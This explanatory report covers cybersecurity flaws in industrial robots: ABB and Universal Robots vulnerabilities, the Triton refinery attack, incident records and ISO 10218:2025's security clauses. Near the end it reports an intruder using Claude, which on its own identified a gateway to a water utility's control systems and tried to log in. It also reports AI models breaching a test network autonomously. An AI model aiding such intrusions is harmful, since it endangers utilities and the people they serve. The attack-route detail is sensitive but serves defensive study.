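Pogliani and colleagues accepted that safeguards built to the standards can limit the harm from an attack. They were more worried about cobots, which are not always small (one FANUC model can carry 35 kg). They suggested extending risk management under documents such as ISO/TS 15066 to cover security. They also studied software from a second manufacturer, Universal Robots, and found that it too relied on a trusted network.

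Malicious software could reach even robots that were not connected to a network. Pogliani and colleagues came across a KUKA controller from 2011 that had no network connection and ran antivirus software, yet had been infected with spyware from a USB device. The spyware was designed to steal passwords for online games, so the robot was not its target. The case shows how easily malicious software can reach an isolated controller, but not that such software could manipulate the robot.

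### Robot programs and later findings

The 2017 experiment tested one robot model in a laboratory, with full access to the equipment. Quarta and colleagues considered it representative because ABB, COMAU, FANUC, KUKA and Yaskawa all build their controllers in a similar way. They acknowledged, however, that other controllers might not have the same flaws despite their similar design.

Later work by the same group looked for weaknesses that manufacturers might share, focusing mainly on the programs that control robots. Each large manufacturer has its own programming language. In a 2019 study, Pogliani and colleagues found that ABB's login system restricted what users could do through the pendant but not what their programs could do. An operator with permission only to edit and run programs could write one that read or changed files anywhere on the controller, including the list of users and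 passwords.

*Detecting Insecure Code Patterns in Industrial Robot Programs* (Pogliani, Maggi and colleagues, 2020) then compared the programming languages of eight robot manufacturers. All eight let a program exchange data with other devices, for example to receive the position of the next part from a camera. Most also let it read and write files or load further code while running. The common robot operating systems had no mechanism to confine a program to the resources it needed. If a program accepts coordinates from the network without checking them, an attacker who impersonates the camera can steer the arm.

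Such programs exist outside the laboratory. The team built a tool that searches robot programs for insecure patterns and tested it on 100 program files, according to *Guarding the Factory Floor* (2020), a talk about the work. Trend Micro (2020) reported 40 instances of vulnerable open-source code across the whole project and said that the languages, some of them decades old, "were designed without an active attacker model in mind". Programmers seemed to discuss the problem little. Pogliani and colleagues estimated that 2.3% of about 470,000 pages on eleven online forums for industrial automation contained words such as "security", "vulnerability" or "attack".

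The 2020 study therefore supports one part of the 2017 findings quite strongly, by showing that several manufacturers, not just ABB, had designed their robots on the assumption that everything on the factory network could be trusted. It provides less evidence about injuries, because the researchers described their attack scenarios as fictitious and their tool only examined program code. It did not test whether a robot's safety functions would have stopped the resulting movement.

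Researchers and manufacturers have also kept finding flaws in individual products. In December 2021, for instance, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2021) warned users about a vulnerability in ABB's robot software that could let someone change data without authorisation. ABB had issued an update, but each factory again had to install it itself.

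## Flaws reported in Universal Robots arms, 2017 to 2026

Universal Robots, a Danish company owned by the American firm Teradyne, makes cobots that usually work without a cage. Their safety therefore depends more on the speed, force and space limits stored in the controller than a fenced arm's does. When researchers took over an ABB arm in 2017, ABB could cite the fence around it as a safeguard.

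Security researchers have studied two generations of Universal Robots arms, the CB3 series (the UR3, UR5 and UR10) and its successor, the e-Series (including the UR3e and UR5e). In both, a general-purpose computer runs the task program, the display and the network connections, while other electronics handle the safety functions. Nearly all the published flaws are in the general-purpose computer. How dangerous they are depends largely on whether an attacker who controls that computer also controls the safety functions.

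### Safety limits changed over the network

In January 2017 the security company IOActive told six robot manufacturers about nearly 50 vulnerabilities in their products. It published the details in August, including six flaws in the software of the CB3 series. According to IOActive, an attacker on the same network could combine these flaws to change the arm's safety limits, disable its emergency buttons and sensors, and remove its safety planes, virtual walls the arm must not cross. The attacker could then move the arm at will.

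Integrators commonly write the checksum of the safety settings on the robot's hardware so that anyone can compare it with the current one. IOActive could alter the settings and still match the recorded checksum, so this comparison would not have revealed the change. A cryptographic signature would have made the change far harder to hide.

Ordinary network commands to the controller could affect the robot's movements but not its safety settings. The main computer stored those settings, so anyone who controlled it could rewrite them, but the researchers could not change them any other way.

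The demonstration used Universal Robots' simulator and the actual control program from a robot. IOActive also described a video of an arm swinging wildly. Because a simulator has no safety electronics, the work is good evidence that the main computer would load altered limits, but weaker evidence of how the safety board in a physical arm would respond.

A robot without its safety limits could do serious harm. IOActive cited a study from the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal, which found that even the fairly small UR5 is powerful enough to seriously injure a person. IOActive added that the arms can fracture a skull even at low speed. The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 are meant to prevent even far milder injuries. Universal Robots' list of hazards for integrators already included mistakes due to unauthorised changes to the safety settings, and the company told integrators to protect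 those settings with a password.

A company spokesman responded that its products "undergo rigorous safety certification", according to Fortune's *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017). That was presumably true, but it did not address IOActive's findings, because an arm could comply fully with the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 and still be open to this attack.

SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reported that Rethink Robotics, another cobot maker, had fixed its flaws by February, although the company told Firstpost that two remained in the education and research versions of its robots. Universal Robots' May 2017 software still had every flaw, according to IOActive (2017). The researchers saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. Universal Robots does not seem to have said publicly whether it later fixed all six.

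### The 2018 government advisory

In 2018 the US government published *Universal Robots Robot Controllers*, an advisory on two vulnerabilities in the CB3.1 controller. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now keeps it in its archive. The more serious vulnerability, CVE-2018-10635, scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The controller ran robot programs sent by anyone who could reach it over the network, without checking who they were, which could give the sender full control of the controller's computer. The other, CVE-2018-10633, scored 7.3. It came from login details built into the software, which might let an attacker reset the controller's passwords.

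IOActive disclosed CVE-2018-10635 first, and the Milan and Trend Micro researchers who ran the ABB experiment later reported both flaws to the government. The advisory lists a newer software version than the one IOActive had criticised, so at least one of the flaws was still present a year or more after IOActive's report.

Universal Robots offered four recommendations:

- Let only trusted people near the control box and the teach pendant.
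- Connect the robot to a network only if the application requires it.
- Keep the robot off the open internet and behind a firewall.
- Make the robot's part of the network as small as possible.

The advisory lists no software update. The company seems to have regarded open access from the factory network as a property of the product rather than a defect.

### The dispute with Alias Robotics

Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells security tools for robots, began working on the problem in 2019. It says it reported a large number of vulnerabilities to Universal Robots and waited more than 100 days without a substantive answer. In December 2019 it publicly demonstrated ransomware for Universal Robots arms (software that locks a machine until the owner pays). According to Alias Robotics, Universal Robots staff at the event indicated that they knew of no security issues that affected safety.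 At the end of March 2020 Alias Robotics began publishing its findings, in what it called the week of Universal Robots' bugs.

After five days the list had 86 entries, 76% of them with a severity score of 7 or higher. These figures overstate the safety risk, because only about seven entries concern how Universal Robots had designed or configured its product. The rest are flaws in common open-source software, such as Python and OpenSSL, that the company had failed to keep up to date. Some of these flaws could help an intruder, but others, such as a bug in a program that unpacks zip files, have little bearing on whether an arm will hit someone.

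The seven entries include flaws in how the controller handled add-on software. It installed add-ons without checking whether anyone had tampered with them, then let them run with unlimited privileges. Another entry concerned the Dashboard Server, a network service for controlling the robot remotely. *CVE-2020-10265 Detail* (2020), a record in the US National Vulnerability Database, states that the service had no login, so anyone who could reach it could start and stop programs or shut the robot down. The record also mentions "reset safety" without explaining the term. This flaw affected the e-Series as well as the older arms.

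Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the chief technology officer of Alias Robotics, said in a press statement that "Universal Robots is ignoring cyber security on its products." According to Alias, Universal Robots held that customers should add security to an open robot themselves.

Alias had a commercial interest in the dispute, since it sold licences for the toolbox that contained its attack programs and advised owners to look for security products. Its account of the private exchanges is also one-sided. But Universal Robots took much the same position in a statement it added to the database record in 2022, writing that CB2 and CB3 arms are designed for networks where "security relies on boundary protection (firewalls) and trusted clients".

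By then Universal Robots had begun to change its newer arms. Version 5.10 of PolyScope, the robots' operating software, added a built-in firewall and made it easier to send commands through an encrypted connection that requires a login. The company also advised owners, in *Secure setup of UR cobots*, to change the default administrator password, which anyone can find with a web search.

Version 5.14 went further and closed network access by default. This applied only to newly purchased robots and newly created memory cards, according to *Default Security settings will change in upcoming Polyscope 5.14*, a notice on the company's forum. Later updates kept any settings an owner had already changed. An older e-Series arm could therefore run current software with all its previous connections still open.

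### Inside the controllers

*Robot Teardown* (Mayoral-Vilches, Glera-Picón and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at Alias dismantled a UR3, a UR3e and a MiR-100, the wheeled robot whose safety controller still had its factory password. Teradyne, which owns Universal Robots, also owns the MiR-100's maker. Over two years the group found more than 100 flaws in the three robots and obtained 17 new CVE numbers.

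The older UR3 runs its safety logic on a separate circuit board from the main computer. The researchers questioned the quality of the safety design because the manufacturer of the board's microcontroller does not warrant it for safety-critical equipment. This is weak evidence because, as the researchers note, the chip's data sheet also lists industrial automation and motor control among its applications. Engineers can also reach a high Performance Level with fairly ordinary parts if they duplicate and monitor them.

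In the UR3e, the computer and the safety logic share one board. The safety logic uses a different kind of chip, a field-programmable gate array, which the researchers considered a much more reasonable choice. The number of boards does not by itself determine whether the computer can change the safety limits. The older generation has separate boards, but in IOActive's simulated attack on it, the safety settings were on the main computer.

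Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also removed the UR3e's controller and used a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to make the arm perform simple movements. This set-up had no safety functions, and they advised against using it in production. Building it requires physical access to the robot, and someone with that access has simpler ways to make the arm dangerous.

The researchers mitigated the password problem in the MiR-100 by putting an ordinary commercial firewall inside the robot, between its main computer and its safety controller. They did not have to change the robot's own software.

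### The Dashboard Server flaw of 2026

Vera Mens of Claroty, an industrial security company, found a worse flaw in the Dashboard Server than the missing login. Anyone who could reach the service could run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. This let an intruder take over the whole computer, whereas in 2020 an intruder could only use the functions that the service offered. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) disclosed the flaw on 11 May 2026, with a severity score of 9.8.

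According to the advisory, an attack is possible only if the owner has the Dashboard Server switched on and the attacker can reach it over the network. Universal Robots added that its arms are not designed to be directly accessible from the internet and that company firewalls typically prevent this. The flaw affects versions of PolyScope 5 before 5.25.1, which fixes it. Owners who cannot update straight away can switch the Dashboard Server off, limit it to trusted devices, or isolate the robot from the business network.

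NVD's *CVE-2026-8153 Detail* initially gave 5.21.1 as the first safe version, while the manufacturer and CISA both gave 5.25.1. Operators who relied on the database could have left a vulnerable robot running because they thought it was up to date.

On 24 March 2026, seven weeks before the disclosure, Universal Robots warned in its *SAFETY NOTICE* (2026) that in versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 network services could keep running even when the robot's menu showed them as disabled. The built-in firewall still blocked access to them unless a user had opened it. It is unclear whether the Dashboard Server was among the affected services. If it was, an owner who had opened the firewall and later switched the service off in the menu may have remained exposed. Version 5.25.1 fixed this problem too, so anyone who had installed it in response to the March notice already had the fix for Mens's flaw.

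CISA knew of no public exploitation when it published its own advisory, *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026), on 14 May. It classified the attack as automatable, meaning a program could carry it out against many robots without a person directing each attempt.

Mens told SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that customers connect Universal Robots arms to networks in order to send data to a central system, operate other equipment or control the robot remotely. These networks are generally not open to the public, but they are often flat, meaning that any device on them can reach any other. An attacker who gets into one computer may therefore be able to reach every robot. Mens said the least severe outcome would be complete control of a single cobot, which could endanger people, and the worst would be control of a whole fleet and the equipment attached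 to it.

The severity scores do not reflect this. The flaw rates 9.3 under the newer version of the scoring system, and that score assumes no effect on any system beyond the robot's controller.

### Control of the computer and control of the safety functions

In an interview for *Cobots vs. Hackers* (Dodds, 2026), Martin Olesen, head of software product management at Universal Robots, said that fears of hackers making cobots strike workers are not warranted today. He said cobots have "independent, safety-rated functions" that should still stop the arm and limit its speed and force after an attacker has taken over the main controller.

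This description of the hardware is plausible, but a safety function could work independently of the main computer and still accept new limits from it. IOActive's work suggests that the older arms had this weakness, at least in simulation. No comparable public test seems to exist for the e-Series or for PolyScope X, the company's newest software platform.

Chan, Chow and Tang describe a Universal Robots arm on which a separate safety password protects the limits, and changing that password requires the current one. PolyScope X has three independent passwords, one of them for safety. Universal Robots says in its *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment* that breaking through one layer of protection does not give unrestricted access to the system. A safety password will stop a curious worker at the pendant, but whether it stops someone who controls the operating system depends on which part of the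 controller checks it.

Universal Robots wrote that CVE-2026-8153 could compromise the controller "with high impact to confidentiality, integrity, and availability". Neither its advisory nor CISA's mentions the safety functions, so readers cannot tell from them whether an attacker could have raised a force limit on an e-Series arm.

An attacker may not need to change any limits to hurt someone. The March safety notice, republished by the dealer Automation Distribution, describes the danger to an operator who is moving the arm in manual mode and standing within its reach. If someone else connects to a service that should have been off, and the service fails to reject their command, the arm may move unexpectedly. The notice warns of serious injury or death. It rates the probability as low, which is reasonable because several things have to go wrong together. Even so, the warning is hard to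 reconcile with Olesen's assurance five months later. Universal Robots' own *Cybersecurity Requirements* is more cautious than Olesen and warns that a poorly secured network "can introduce security and safety risks".

Outside researchers now have less freedom to test the robots' safety functions. Under a disclosure policy that took effect on 26 August 2026, Universal Robots promises not to take legal action against people who report flaws in good faith and follow its rules. One rule forbids them to influence, bypass or disable the safety functions, or even to measure how they respond. Anyone who suspects a way to affect a safety function must stop, leave the robot off and report it at once. The company says it gives such reports its highest priority.

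Caution is reasonable because a careless test could injure someone. But the policy already requires researchers to work in a locked, empty test cell with nobody in the robot's reach, so the additional ban does little to protect people during the test. Its effect is mostly to ensure that evidence about the safety functions comes from the company or with its permission. The policy is too recent to explain why nobody published such a test of the e-Series in earlier years.

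### Whether a secure network is enough

Universal Robots wrote in its 2026 advisory that "security of your network is essential to security of your robot," and it has said much the same since 2018. Olesen told Dodds that the network matters far more than the details of how a cobot communicates, and called network segmentation the single most effective control. Segmentation divides a network into zones so that each device can reach only what it needs. For older arms, Olesen recommended a separate zone with its own hardware firewall, restricted access to the pendant and USB sockets, and traffic monitoring.

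This is sound advice. Isolation also protects against undiscovered flaws, which an update cannot do, and for a CB3 arm it may be the main protection available. The company's view of who is responsible is similar to ISO's 2018 guidance, which makes the user responsible for closing unused connections.

The researchers reply partly by pointing to how factories actually operate. Mens considers it fairly easy to get a first foothold in a flat factory network. *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026), a commentary from the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, describes production networks that have grown over many years, in which machines can still communicate because they once had to and nobody later dared to change it. Neither source gives figures, so it is unclear how many robots are exposed in this way. Dodds points out that complete isolation is also impractical for many owners, because they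 bought connected robots to use the connection.

Alias made a different objection in 2020. Even a diligent owner can protect a robot only against known weaknesses, and the firm doubted that owners and integrators had been told about them. The faulty menu of 2026 supports this point. ISO can make users responsible for closing connections, but users depend on the manufacturer to provide a working switch and to tell them promptly if it fails.

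Universal Robots has addressed some of its critics' concerns. PolyScope X ships with its network services switched off and lets the company deliver security updates without disturbing the customer's robot programs. In 2019 Alias got no answer from the manufacturer, so it had to ask outside bodies for CVE numbers. Teradyne's robotics division has been able to assign these numbers itself since June 2025, and it holds a certificate for secure product development under IEC 62443, the industrial security standard.

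Olesen said the company aims for PolyScope X to meet Security Level 1 of that standard by 2027. Level 1 is the lowest of four levels and covers casual or accidental violations, so it offers little assurance against someone as determined as the IOActive researchers.

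## The Triton malware and the record of attacks on robots

Researchers carried out the attacks on ABB, MiR and Universal Robots machines to find out what was possible. But in 2017, intruders attacked a certified safety system at a working refinery, installing malware known as Triton on the controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency.

### The attack on the refinery

A large chemical plant usually has one set of controllers to run the process and another, the safety instrumented system, to halt it if dangerous conditions such as excess pressure occur. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, dates the attack on a Saudi refinery's safety controllers to August 2017 in its *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). According to Hart Energy, earlier reports had identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, a complex on the Red Sea coast.

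The most detailed official account is the indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. It alleges that the intruders hacked the refinery's systems between May and September 2017 and installed Triton on safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. They designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. But Triton caused a fault that led the safety system to shut the refinery down twice.

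Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, reached a similar conclusion within months. It assessed with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing a way to cause physical damage and had stopped the plant by accident (quoted in The Washington Times, 2017). None of these accounts mentions an injury.

Martin Giles reported in MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the plant blamed the first shutdown on a mechanical glitch and called in investigators only after the second.

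The United States blamed a Russian state institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics. The Treasury's sanctions office blocked the institute's property under US jurisdiction on 23 October 2020 (OFAC, 2020). The Treasury called the institute "connected to the destructive Triton malware", according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*. A grand jury indicted one of the institute's programmers, Evgeny Gladkikh, in June 2021, and the Department of Justice unsealed the charges in March 2022. E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* reported that the State Department offered $10 million for information on him. No court seems to have tested the evidence, and Gladkikh's department had publicly presented its research on threats to infrastructure as defensive.

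The group probably had other targets besides the refinery. The indictment alleges that in 2018 the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* reports a finding by FireEye, then Mandiant's parent company, that the same group had entered a second facility, which FireEye did not name.

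### What the certificate was worth

The controllers belonged to Schneider's Triconex line, which uses three processors that check one another. The product was certified to safety integrity level (SIL) 3, the highest level that process plants normally use. According to Mandiant, the shutdown began when the application program failed a check between the processors.

A precaution against accidental faults therefore exposed a deliberate attack, and the controllers stopped the plant safely when something inside them went wrong, as they were certified to do. But the attack was detected only because the attackers made a mistake. Redundant processors that all accept the same altered program will produce matching results, so comparing them would not reveal the alteration.

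The numbers behind a SIL have the same limitation. For a safety system that rarely has to act, engineers express the SIL as the chance that the system fails when needed, which for SIL 3 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every ten years and the safety system fails one time in 1,000, the two will coincide once in 10,000 years on average. Multiplying these figures is valid only if the two events are independent. An adversary who controls both sets of controllers can make them happen together, so the 10,000-year estimate does not apply to such an attack.

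After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended an alarm whenever the controller's physical switch was in the programming position, and told owners to remove the key and keep it secure. An intruder on the network cannot turn a key, but a mode switch in software, like the one on ABB's YuMi, does not give this protection.

### How a robot cell differs from a refinery

Disabling a refinery's safety system hurts nobody until something else goes wrong, such as a rise in pressure. A cobot's safety functions are active all the time, and a person may be within reach during every cycle. If someone raises the speed limit, the next ordinary movement could be too fast. An attack on a robot may therefore need fewer steps to hurt somebody.

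A refinery's safety controllers are normally separate machines from those that run the process. In a robot, the safety and ordinary control functions usually share a cabinet, and in the UR3e they share a circuit board. Cobots also run the same software in thousands of workplaces, many of them in small firms that have no control engineer or security team.

On the other hand, a refinery is a far more attractive target for a hostile state. A fire or gas release there could kill many people and disrupt a country's fuel supply, while a robot arm can injure only the few people near it. The indictment describes a campaign of about four months against one plant, and a government seems unlikely to put that much effort into attacking a packing line.

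Stopping a robot also costs less than shutting down a refinery. An unplanned refinery shutdown is expensive and carries its own risks, so operators are reluctant to trigger one on suspicion alone. A robot arm can usually stop in under a second and restart a few minutes later, so designers can make it stop whenever its settings look doubtful.

### The incident record for robots

No public report seems to describe an attacker injuring someone through an industrial robot, or a confirmed case of anyone outside research deliberately altering such a robot's movements or safety settings. IOActive saw no sign that attackers had used the flaws it found, and CISA knew of no exploitation of the 2026 Dashboard Server flaw. The closest industrial case is probably the spyware on a KUKA controller, though that spyware was not aimed at the robot.

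Household robots have a slightly worse record. ABC News in Australia reported in 2024 that hackers had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and, in one home, shouted racial slurs through the robot's loudspeaker. These machines are too small to do much physical harm, but the case shows that some people will hijack a robot for no obvious gain.

Robots have killed people by accident. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In 78% of those deaths, a robot struck the worker while moving under its own power.

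The absence of reported attacks is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an attack has to be recognised before it can be reported. If an arm hits a worker too hard, the obvious explanations are a badly chosen limit, a faulty sensor or a worker in the wrong place. An altered speed limit looks much like one that the integrator entered wrongly. IOActive also showed in simulation that an attacker could keep the recorded checksum unchanged. Even at Petro Rabigh, which had far more specialists on hand, staff mistook the first shutdown for an ordinary fault.

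Someone would then have to report it. In the United States, the employer must tell the workplace safety agency about a death, an amputation or a hospital admission, and give a brief description of what happened. That duty does not include examining the controller for tampering. An attack that ruined parts or stopped production without hurting anyone would not fall under it at all. The integrator may have left years earlier, and the manufacturer may hear of the incident only if the customer asks for help. (European law places separate reporting duties on manufacturers.)

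Disclosure can also take a long time. The public learned of Triton about four months after the second shutdown. Attackers struck Poland's energy sector in December 2025. They also targeted a second heat and power plant that month, but this became public only in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

Still, a large or repeated campaign against one popular robot model would probably have come to light by now, because several security firms make their living from threats to industrial equipment and would have every reason to publicise a real attack. A single altered setting in one factory might well have gone unreported.

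### What the vulnerability databases count

The US National Vulnerability Database covers products of every kind, and Alias Robotics started a separate Robot Vulnerability Database. Both list flaws that researchers have found, whether or not attackers have used them.

Researchers such as IOActive and Alias found many flaws wherever they looked closely, but the number of known flaws in a manufacturer's robots depends heavily on which robots researchers choose to examine. Universal Robots has a long list partly because a small security firm can afford to buy one of its arms and take it apart. A manufacturer with no known flaws may have excellent software, or nobody may have examined it.

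The records also include how an attacker could reach each flaw, because the route affects the severity score. An attacker could reach the two Universal Robots controller flaws that score 9.8 over a network without a login. Under version 3.1 of the scoring system, an otherwise identical flaw would score 8.8 if the attacker had to be on the same local network, and 6.8 if the attacker had to touch the machine.

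"Network" in these records means only that an attack can cross from one network to another, so the robot may not be on the internet. Whether a particular arm is exposed depends on the factory's firewalls and connections, which vulnerability databases do not record.

### Attackers in 2026

ISO's 2018 guidance excluded attacks from reasonably foreseeable misuse for legal reasons. Whether a manufacturer can foresee an attack in practice depends on what attackers do, and in 2026 they repeatedly interfered with industrial equipment.

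Many of their targets were programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and conveyors, and often the machinery around a robot. In April the FBI, CISA and four other US bodies issued a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which described disruptions in several sectors. In late July attackers disrupted water systems in more than 30 Minnesota communities. One town lost the use of its water plant and relied on its water tower, according to Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*.

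The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that tampering with such controllers had caused flooding and loss of water pressure. US officials suspected Iran but had not reached a definite conclusion. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

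In August five US agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write attack tools for Siemens controllers. Manufacturing was among the most targeted sectors, and the targeted models included safety controllers, which integrators can use to supervise the gates and scanners around a robot. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably still exploring and preparing. The campaign is evidence of interest in safety equipment, but the agencies did not report that anyone had disabled a safety function, so it does not amount to another Triton attack.

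AI has also helped an intruder who seemed to know little about industrial systems. In January 2026 the intruder broke into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. *AI in the Breach*, a report by Dragos, an industrial security company that took part in the investigation, describes how Claude recognised one server as a gateway towards the control systems without being asked to look for one. Claude then tried to log in and failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder got any further. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, but it concluded that the AI offered no new way of attacking industrial equipment and mainly saved the intruder time and effort.

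CISA took a similar view in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about tools that let AI models carry out stages of an attack by themselves. By November it had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools, some at critical infrastructure organisations. It found that the tools use familiar tactics and weaknesses, but work faster and against more targets.

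Attacks at greater scale matter for robots because obscurity has probably protected many of them. An attacker who must study each target by hand tends to choose one that is valuable or easy to find. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) cites a count of 134,000 industrial control systems exposed to the internet, whereas the Milan and Trend Micro researchers found only 28 entries for robots in 2017. The two searches were nine years apart and used different methods, but the gap is wide enough to help explain why attackers reach pumps before robot arms. Automated tools reduce the work of exploring a factory's internal network and finding the robots there.

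The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while the people who attacked the refinery worked for months.

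The conditions favoured the models because OpenAI's safeguards were off and no human or AI defenders were responding, although the network's computers had automatic protection. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The goal was to take over Windows computers in a research department, and no robot was involved. The test is therefore relevant to the first part of an attack, in which the attacker gets through the company network that Universal Robots and other manufacturers rely on to protect their robot arms.

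## The cybersecurity clauses of ISO 10218:2025

In February 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. It is the first edition to require anyone to consider what an intruder could do after getting through the factory network. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots chaired the working group, which had 160 members, most of them from industry (Nelson Shea, 2025, in *Warning! Explicit Content*). Researchers had repeatedly broken into her company's robot arms. It is normal for a manufacturer to supply the chair for an industrial standard, since most people who know the machines well work for the companies that make them.

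ISO publishes the foreword, contents list and scope of each part for free, but sells the clauses. Hartmann and colleagues compared the full texts, and their comparison seems to be the most detailed public account of what the clauses require.

The cybersecurity clauses are short. In Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the main cybersecurity clause shares a page with the clause on payload settings and the start of the clause on robot classes. Its counterpart in Part 2 also takes up less than a page, according to the contents list in the British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Part 2 has 28 pages on the limits for contact with the human body and how to measure it.

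### What the clauses require

The clause numbers and titles in this table are ISO's own, while the last column follows Hartmann and colleagues.

| Clause | Title | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1, 5.1.16 | Cybersecurity | A cyber threat assessment and, depending on its result, secure communication interfaces, user authentication and encrypted protocols |
| Part 1, 5.3.5 | Parameterization of safety functions | Rules for setting safety parameters by software, with checksums and identifiers |
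| Part 1, 5.3.6 | Communications | Three categories of network, and measures against corrupted, delayed or masked messages |
| Part 1, 7.5.11 | Cybersecurity (handbook) | A description of the functions that prevent unauthorised access, and of the need for organisational measures |
| Part 2, 5.2.16 | Cybersecurity | A cyber threat assessment, and measures against unauthorised access to the control system |
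| Part 2, 5.5.5 | Parameterization of safety functions | Checksums, verification of the configuration, and protection against unauthorised change |
| Part 2, 5.7.6 | Local and remote control | Conditions for activating remote control, and priority for local control |
| Part 2, 7.5.23 | Cybersecurity (handbook) | Information on firewalls, recovery plans and the updates the user has to install |

The most important addition is the cyber threat assessment, in which the manufacturer or integrator works out whether an attack on the control system could create a safety risk. If a cobot accepts programs over the network, for example, the assessor should consider who can reach that connection, whether they could use it to raise the speed limit, and who might be standing near the arm.

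This assessment is separate from the ordinary risk assessment, which follows ISO 12100:2010 and so need not consider attackers. The scope of Part 2 is still limited to intended use and misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator" (ISO, 2025), and ISO's 2018 guidance had placed attacks outside foreseeable misuse. The committee therefore added attackers in one clause without changing the standard's general concept of risk.

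The rules on safety parameters have changed less. ISO/TS 15066 already required the settings to have an identifier and to be protected by a password or something similar. Hartmann and colleagues mention protection against unauthorised change only for Part 2, which applies to integrators. But an integrator can use only the protection that the manufacturer has built in. If anyone who controls the main computer can rewrite the limits, as IOActive found in simulation, no password the integrator chooses will protect them.

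There are also more settings to protect. The 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20, according to Nelson Shea. Several are speed, space or stopping limits that the manufacturer can implement in software.

### Messages and remote commands

The 2011 edition had no rules for sending safety data over a network. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a committee member from the chip maker Analog Devices describes the rules added in 2025. These concentrate on the "black channel" approach, in which designers assume that the network may corrupt, lose or delay any message, and have the devices at each end check for these errors. The rules distinguish the network inside the robot, which links the controller to the joints, from the network outside it.

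A masked message appears to come from a different, trusted sender. This can happen by accident, such as when two devices share an address, or because someone forged the message. Checks against accidental errors will not stop a competent forger, for the same reason that a checksum does not protect stored settings.

How much protection a network needs depends on its category. The categories come from IEC 62280, a standard for railway signalling:

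- In Category 1, the designer knows every device on the network, and the network does not change.
- In Category 2, the network may change, but the designer can rule out unauthorised access.
- In Category 3, the designer has to expect unauthorised access, and IEC 62280 calls for cryptographic protection.

Whoever classifies the network therefore also decides whether to treat attackers as a threat. A factory network might reasonably be in Category 2 when the robot arrives but belong in Category 3 a few years later, after someone connects a remote maintenance service.

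The rules on remote control apply to accidents as well as attacks. A technician in an office who starts the wrong robot by mistake is as dangerous as an intruder, and giving priority to the person beside the arm helps in both cases. Part 2 also requires wireless pendants to be paired with one robot, show which robot they control and detect a lost signal.

Universal Robots' March 2026 safety notice concerned this danger. A rule giving local control priority prohibits the resulting movement, but someone still has to find the software fault that allows it.

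### When the measures apply

The foreword to Part 1 lists cybersecurity among the main changes, but only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". In the foreword to Part 2, the phrase is just "to the extent that it applies".

This excludes much of what most companies mean by cybersecurity. Ransomware can stop production for days, but an arm that stands still is not dangerous. Stealing a task program injures nobody either. The small path error from the 2017 ABB experiment is a harder case, since a weak weld could endanger the driver of the finished car. Part 2 is meant to protect operators during the robot's installation, use and maintenance, so it probably doesn't cover the driver.

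This limit is sensible for a safety standard, but it can be difficult to apply because attacks often start with a harmless step. A stolen password injures nobody at first, but an intruder could later use it to change a force limit. An assessor who considers each flaw separately could find no safety risk in any of them, even if together they let someone take over the arm.

The Part 1 clause is also conditional. Hartmann and colleagues write that it requires a threat assessment, secure interfaces, authentication and encrypted protocols if the assessment finds that a threat "may lead to a security risk(s)". Their sentence is unclear on two points.

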